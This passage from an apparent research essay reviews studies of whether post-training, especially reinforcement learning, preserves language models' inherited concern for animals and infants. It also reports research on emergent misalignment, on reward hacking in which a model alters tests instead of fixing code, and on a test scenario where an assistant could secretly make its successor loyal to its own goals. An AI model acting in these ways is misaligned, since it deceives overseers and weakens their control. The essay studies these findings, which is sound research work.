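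*RL's Razor* (2025) found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised training, and attributes the difference to where the training outputs come from. RL reinforces outputs that the model already produces, so it tends to stay close to the starting model. Supervised training can pull the model towards text it would rarely have written. Across both methods, the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot, accounting for 71% of the variation in the language-model experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised training causes more forgetting than RL.

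In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a disposition. They gave unsafe requests to Qwen2.5 models before and after training on mathematics or code, and used another model to judge whether the answers were harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning but rose by about 25 points after supervised training. Some individual changes were larger than the averages suggest. For example, one mathematics model's share fell from 63% to 38% on the largest set of requests. The models with supervised training came from other teams, so their training data may account for part of the difference.

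Luo and colleagues trained models that handle both images and text on a series of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that RL caused the models to forget earlier tasks. They argue that previous studies underestimated forgetting by using old datasets, which the models may have seen before, or a narrow range of tasks. The usual KL penalty did not reduce forgetting and made the models worse at learning new tasks.

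Findings differ on how much RL changes a model, and the amount probably depends on the training tasks. None of these studies measured concern for vulnerable beings. Most measured abilities, and a model could stop mentioning an animal's suffering and still score as well on a test of knowledge or coding. The results make it plausible that a short RL run on mathematics leaves most inherited concern in place, but they do not support the same conclusion about long training on many kinds of task.

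### Losing concern and losing its bias

RL could reduce a model's concern for everyone, change whom it favours, or do both. A model's level of concern is how strongly it responds to need on average. Its bias is how differently it responds to beings with equal need, such as the round-faced and long-faced dogs in the earlier example. A model can lose most of its concern and still favour the round-faced dog, or it can become equally concerned about both dogs.

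According to the formula, RL changes the bias only if the extra reward for mentioning suffering differs between the two dogs. If the extra reward is the same, RL multiplies the odds of a mention by the same factor for each dog, so the ratio between the two odds does not change.

The table gives another invented example with β = 0.5. At the start, the model mentions suffering with probability 0.70 for the round-faced dog and 0.50 for the long-faced one. The second column gives the extra reward for mentioning suffering, with the round-faced dog first.

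| Source of reward | Extra reward | Round-faced dog | Long-faced dog | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| Human raters who respond to the face | +0.50, +0.25 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 3.8 |
| Written principle applied equally | +0.50, +0.50 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| Task success, concern costs nothing | 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| Task success, concern lowers the score | −0.50, −0.50 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 2.3 |

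The equal principle narrows the gap in probability from 20 percentage points to 13 because the round-faced dog's probability is already near its maximum, as were the results for identified children in some of Raiyan's experiments. The preference remains and could show clearly again in a harder test, so researchers should compare odds as well as percentages.

### Human raters

Raters could amplify a bias even if they respond to cues only slightly. The rewards in the table imply, under the formula that turns human choices into reward scores, that raters prefer the answer that mentions suffering 62% of the time for the round-faced dog and 56% for the long-faced one. This six-point difference raises the odds ratio from 2.3 to 3.8, and a smaller β would raise it further.

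Neoteny bias and salience bias should therefore both grow if the raters share them. The level of concern could rise or fall, because raters may reward sympathy in a conversation about a sick pet but mark down an answer that brings up slaughter when the user asked for a lamb recipe.

These predictions are inferences from how people behave in other experiments. No published study appears to have tested whether the people who rate assistants' answers respond to babyish descriptions. Raters also disagree with one another. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which raters agreed in 68% and 72% of cases, and note that many projects recruit only from the United States, or only from the United States and Southeast Asia. A reward model trained on their choices may therefore learn one region's views about which animals deserve sympathy.

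### Written principles

Developers can instead write down principles and have another language model judge answers against them, so the trained model's concern for animals should depend heavily on what they write. A principle of considering every being that can suffer could protect concern for dogs and extend it to animals that raters would overlook. One that puts human interests first could reduce concern for animals whenever human and animal interests conflict.

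An impartial principle may not reduce bias, because a judge that scores one answer at a time cannot detect whether the model would have shown less concern for a plainer animal. To reduce it, the judge would have to compare answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue, and give lower scores when the model treats the two beings differently. The judge also learned from human text, so it may apply the principle more readily to a puppy than to a rat.

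Concern learned in this way may also depend on whether the model expects a judge to reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that, as RL for capabilities continued, an OpenAI model's behaviour depended increasingly on what the model believed was rewarded.

### Checkable task success

Software that checks a sum or runs a program does not examine concern, so the simplest prediction is that neither its level nor its bias will change. Cho and colleagues make this more precise. If training reaches the optimum, the change in a trait can be no larger than

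|Cov(c, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(r / β)

Here c measures the trait, such as whether a plan mentions suffering, and Cov(c, w) measures how the trait varies with reward across the starting model's outputs. If the trait and reward are independent, the trait does not change.

Whether a plan mentions the pigs' suffering and whether it passes the software's checks may be related by accident. Suppose that 50% of the plans that mention the suffering pass, compared with 60% of the others. With a very weak penalty, the trained model produces almost only plans that pass, in their original proportions, so the probability of a mention falls from 0.6 to 0.30 / 0.54, or about 0.56. The difference in pass rates might arise because plans in the style of a technical manual are more often correct and mention suffering less.

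A direct penalty reduces the probability of a mention much more. If every mention also lost one hundredth of a point, with β at 0.001, that probability would fall below 0.0001. Rewards for speed, brevity or low fuel use can impose such a penalty even if nobody intends to discourage concern. Because the penalty would be the same for a round-faced animal and a long-faced one, the model's concern for both could almost disappear while the odds ratio between them stayed the same.

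Reinforcement learning could weaken a model's concern for animals even if the reward never depended on its kind words or how it treated an animal. *Learning When to Think* trains models to answer quickly or stop reasoning early when a task allows it. Claude Haiku 4.5 spared most animals in the tractor experiment only when it could reason first, so training a model like this to reason less could remove much of its concern. Associating a babyish description with a sympathetic phrase takes little reasoning, so that bias might survive better than the concern.

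## What has been measured when models with inherited concern are trained further

Researchers have rarely tested these predictions about concern directly. Only one published experiment appears to have strengthened a language model's concern for animals and then measured how much of it remained after unrelated training. Other studies have measured how similar training affects related traits, such as generosity, cooperation and safe behaviour.

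### Compassion from synthetic documents

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. Midtraining is a late phase of next-token training on selected text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents in the style of policy memos, research abstracts and news reports. It was instructed to include realistic statistics and mention supposed Berkeley research, according to which helpful, harmless and honest AI systems "naturally develop empathy for non-human entities". The documents presented attention to animal welfare as something competent institutions practise because it brings better results, but never told the reader to care about animals.

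Another copy of the model learned from a similar number of questions and answers that favoured animals. In one exchange, a user asks whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer cruel treatment, and the assistant replies that they can be. Both copies started from the version of Llama that Meta had already trained as an assistant.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the copies on ANIMA, their 26-question benchmark. One question asks how to move a colony of foxes out of a city park. In another, a farmer wants to spray 1,200 acres of corn against aphids and doesn't mention other animals. A grading model passes or fails each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it considers the animals' interests or suggests less harmful options. Refusing to discuss the problem scores badly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained the copies further on ordinary instructions unrelated to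 animals.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage shrank from 36 percentage points to 6, and then to half a point, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 2,500 examples, after which both scores rose, although the new examples had nothing to do with animals. ANIMA therefore seems to measure skill at answering questions as well as concern. In a separate test, 5,000 ordinary examples raised the score of the base version of Llama from 10% to between 17% and 20%.

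The model trained on animal documents lost its advantage over the copy trained on questions and answers, but that copy had also learned to favour animals. A fairer test of whether the added concern survives is to compare the model with one that had no such training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one on documents about urban density, generated in the same way as the animal documents. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the urban-density model 44.8%, so some of the added concern had survived.

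The paper's list of contributions includes increases in compassion that survive later fine-tuning, but its abstract reports that the advantage disappears. The 11-point difference from the urban-density model supports a modest claim of survival. The results do not support the further conclusion that compassion learned from documents is more robust than compassion learned from questions and answers, because the model trained on documents lost 29 points and the one trained on questions and answers lost none.

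The initial comparison also used unequal amounts of training data. The copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, while the copy trained on questions and answers learned from 0.19 million, about 27 times fewer, because the documents were longer and only the words of the answers counted in question-and-answer training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they compared two whole training procedures, so they cannot attribute the difference in results to the documents' format.

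Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. The researchers had three models write documents from the same template. Training on Gemini's documents produced a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. The researchers suggest that Gemini's broader training made its documents better, but Gemini may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing. Nobody has yet checked its grades against those of human experts. Both researchers work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that campaigns for compassion in AI, so an independent replication would be more valuable.

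### Transfer to humans, and a first test with RL

The animal documents never mentioned human welfare, but the model trained on them also scored significantly higher than the urban-density model on a short benchmark of compassion towards people, both before and after further instruction tuning. One question comes from someone who is tired of a homeless person asking for money outside the office and wants to make it stop. An answer passes if it shows compassion for the homeless person.

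Brazilek and Tidmarsh interpret this as a sign that the training strengthened a general concept of compassion. That would fit the general-need hypothesis, but the documents also repeated that AI assistants are empathetic. The model may have learned to play a kinder assistant, who would be kind to homeless people as well as foxes. Another of their experiments favours this explanation. In it, documents that linked compassion to AI assistants raised ANIMA scores more than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. The evidence about compassion for people is also weak, because only five of the benchmark's questions test it directly and both models often rambled or produced gibberish.

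The same experiment included a small test of RL. After training base models on the documents, Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave some of them ordinary instruction tuning and others RL with a reward model that scored general helpfulness. Instruction tuning greatly reduced the ANIMA scores, but RL did not. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL disturbs unrelated abilities less than supervised training does. However, a short or ineffective RL run would also preserve the scores, and the paper doesn't report how much RL changed the models.

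### Reversion toward pretraining

Three thousand documents are a poor proxy for the enormous body of human writing from which models inherit concern. There is some reason to think that dispositions learned from the larger source last longer.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat training as a form of data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. They consider a model that has learned from a large dataset, such as pretraining text, and a small one, such as examples of safe answers. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a little training on new data harms the model's fit to each dataset roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

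(loss of fit to small dataset) / (loss of fit to large dataset) ≈ (size of large dataset) / (size of small dataset)

If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the set of safe answers, new training should damage what the model learned from the safe answers about 10,000 times as much as what it learned from pretraining. The researchers compare the pretraining text to a stiff spring and the safe answers to a loose one, joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the loose spring far more.

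Researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, as expected if the models were approaching their original behaviour. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

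On this account, concern from pretraining should outlast concern that developers add with a few thousand examples, so the rapid decline of the document-trained Llama is unsurprising. But a model that reverts towards pretraining goes back to imitating the whole mix of writers it learned to predict, including whoever wrote the livestock manual. If instruction tuning had made the model more likely to write like the kind ones, reversion would reduce the assistant's concern.

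Ji and colleagues also trained their models in the opposite direction from the earlier training, which is a harsher test than training on something unrelated. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on their theory and proposes that reversion comes mainly from examples that differ sharply from what the model would have written. By that reasoning, routine spreadsheet tasks would do less damage than callous answers about animals. No RL results support either prediction, because Ji and colleagues used only supervised training.

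### Dispositions planted during pretraining

A stronger test is to instil a disposition during pretraining while keeping everything else the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for the disposition to behave safely as an AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems reject a tempting but harmful option. For another, they added documents in which the AI systems take that option.

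The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with a safe and an unsafe choice. In one, the assistant must design its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. Across all the scenarios, the model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe option 45% of the time. Training on documents about well-behaved AI cut this to 9%, and training on documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. The documents about good behaviour also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on questions from textbooks, even though the researchers had written no documents to match those questions.

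All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference training, on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the unsafe option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This disposition from pretraining survived far more later training than was applied to the models trained on the compassion documents.

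Early exposure was not essential. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, the unsafe rate after instruction and preference training was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% for documents spread throughout. Neither test used a special prompt. Timing alone therefore does not explain why the document-trained Llama lost its advantage. The amount of later training relative to the documents probably does not explain it either, because Llama's 5,000 unrelated examples would have needed to average over 1,000 tokens each to contain more text than the documents, which is unusually long for such data.

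Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, since they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model. The experiments also differed in scale and in what they measured. The smallest version of one used hundreds of millions of synthetic tokens, while the other used about five million. Picking one of two written options may reveal a faint disposition that a model no longer expresses when it writes its own answer.

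After later training, a model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI was safer than one pretrained on ordinary text, so a model's final behaviour does not always match its pretraining text. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If the same holds for care, a model pretrained on many cruel stories about animals might become kinder after tuning than one pretrained on few.

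The experiment concerned writing about AI, and no one has repeated it with writing about infants or animals. It also left out RL on checkable tasks, and the researchers could not repeat their runs to measure chance variation because of the cost of pretraining.

### Generosity in reasoning models

Developers have used such RL heavily to build reasoning models. Several studies have compared how much these models and their predecessors give, but none has compared how they respond to infant cues.

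Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, paired four models with reasoning counterparts. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone who has no say. In the public goods game, four players each choose whether to keep their points or put them into a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among them. Players get back only half of what they contribute, so each ends up with more points by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. The first figure in each cell is for the model without reasoning, and the second is for its reasoning counterpart.

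| Models | Share given in dictator game | Contributed in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47%, 30% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning version gave less in every comparison, as R1 also did in Raiyan's donation experiments. At least part of this difference comes from reasoning at the time of the choice, so it can't all be attributed to RL on checkable tasks eroding a generosity learned from text. The Claude pair is one model with reasoning switched off and on, so a change in weights can't explain its results. And when Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps, without training it further, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%.

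Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a longer public goods game over 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and people in the original experiment contributed 18.3. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. But o3-mini's contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting to 12.6 at its high one.

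These games are weak evidence about care for the vulnerable, because the other players are anonymous and need nothing. A model's choices may depend more on what it reasons about than on whether it reasons. Models in a game have reason to calculate payoffs, and one of GPT-4o's sequences of steps ended with an instruction to ensure its self-interest. In the tractor experiment, by contrast, reasoning made Claude Haiku 4.5 spare more animals when the instructions mentioned morality. To isolate the effect of RL on concern, researchers would have to compare models before and after RL while holding the amount of reasoning constant.

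### When narrow training changes a whole character

Further training can also change concern even when the training data isn't about concern. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines models trained to write code with security flaws. Such models can begin to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

The two main explanations have different consequences for inherited concern. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the change to erosion of the model's earlier safety training. If that is right, the narrow training removes what developers added and leaves the base model's concern roughly unchanged. The other explanation is that the model infers what sort of character writes insecure code without warning anyone, and starts to play that character in every context. Careless or malicious authors would then gain weight in the mixture of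 authors, and concern for a crying baby could fall even though no training example mentioned a baby.

Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, can have a similar effect. For instance, a programming model might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that learning to do this under realistic conditions made a model misbehave more broadly. Ordinary safety training then restored good behaviour in chat-like conversations but not in tasks where the model acted on its own. Documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character prevented the broader misbehaviour.

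The last result supports the explanation based on character, since the documents changed what cheating implied about the cheater. It also means that what a model inherits from text can reduce its concern. Human writing often portrays people who cheat as selfish or cruel, so a model that has absorbed this association may become less caring when RL rewards it for cheating. Concern from pretraining may offer little protection, since Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. None of these experiments measured concern for infants or animals, so a decline in that concern is a prediction.

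A model's values may also affect how it responds to training. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues used animal welfare to study what a model does when training conflicts with its values.

### Training for care on purpose

A more basic problem with the tests of finished assistants is that some developers now train for care deliberately. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic aims to make all of Claude's training consistent with this document. The constitution lists the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among the values Claude should weigh.

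The constitution does not specify how much an animal's welfare should count. thezvi points out in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the list of values is in no particular order. Other passages could work against concern for animals. Anthropic does not want Claude to lecture or moralise when a user has not asked for ethical guidance, so training could teach Claude to care about the pigs but leave them out of an answer about barn design. Anthropic also wants Claude to give basic safety information whenever human life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it says. That commitment is firmer than one that depends on weighing values.

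If Claude expresses concern for an injured dog, the concern could come from its constitution as well as from human stories about dogs, and the two influences are hard to separate even in principle. Anthropic explains that it uses words such as "virtue" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, given how much human text the model has learned from, so the deliberate training relies on what the model inherited from that text. A low score for concern might mean that the text taught little of it, or that later training taught the model not to express it.

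### Comparing one model's checkpoints

Researchers could find out what came from text by giving the same cue tests to a base model and to the same model after instruction tuning, after preference training and after RL on checkable tasks. Raiyan's comparison of base, instruct and reasoning models came close to this, but it used Rokia's famous story and a $5 limit.

The test should compare the probabilities a model assigns to prepared answers, because in a conversational test a base model's weakness at answering questions could look like indifference.

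In an invented example, the researchers describe two dogs in equal pain, one with a round face and one with a long face, and measure the probability that the model chooses to treat each dog instead of spending the money on repairs. They convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The average of the two log-odds gives the level of concern, and the difference gives the bias.

| Checkpoint | Round-faced dog | Long-faced dog | Level | Bias |
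|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.79 | 0.81 |
| After preference training | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| After RL on checkable tasks | 0.62 | 0.25 | −0.30 | 1.59 |

This model would have learned a bias towards the round face from text. Instruction tuning raised its concern for both dogs and left the bias nearly unchanged. Training on human ratings then almost doubled the bias, and RL removed most of the concern without reducing the bias. Someone who tested only the finished model would see scores of 0.62 and 0.25 for the two dogs and might attribute the whole difference to the text it learned from.

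*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) tracks values in this way, measuring at successive checkpoints how training aimed at one value, such as security or stimulation, affects that value and others. Supervised training aimed at stimulation raised it by 0.253 on average, and preference training raised it by 0.081, with almost identical side effects on other values. Both methods lowered security when they targeted it. A training stage's effect on concern could be just as hard to predict from the stage's purpose.

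Not every developer of open models releases the intermediate checkpoints, and ordinary instruction tuning may shift a model's values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a way to avoid both problems. The researchers took 50,000 examples from a public tuning set and used a language model to remove any that bore on 66 values from a constitution. They then tuned base models on 19,748 of the remaining examples. Researchers studying care could similarly remove examples about looking after anyone, then tune a base model on the rest to produce an assistant that answers questions. If it still favoured the round-faced dog, the tuning examples could not have taught it to do so directly.

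To control for other differences between checkpoints, the tests should use the same wording throughout, including any opening text that suggests an author, and the reasoning model should be tested with its reasoning both on and off. Repeating each training stage several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

Even a base model's concern may come partly from text about AI, not only from people writing about people and animals. Developers can add documents about caring assistants before instruction tuning begins, and the web now contains many accounts of how chatbots behave. Tice and colleagues have released a base model trained on text from which they removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the original. If that model favours a crying infant or a round-faced dog, it probably did not learn to do so from descriptions of caring AI.
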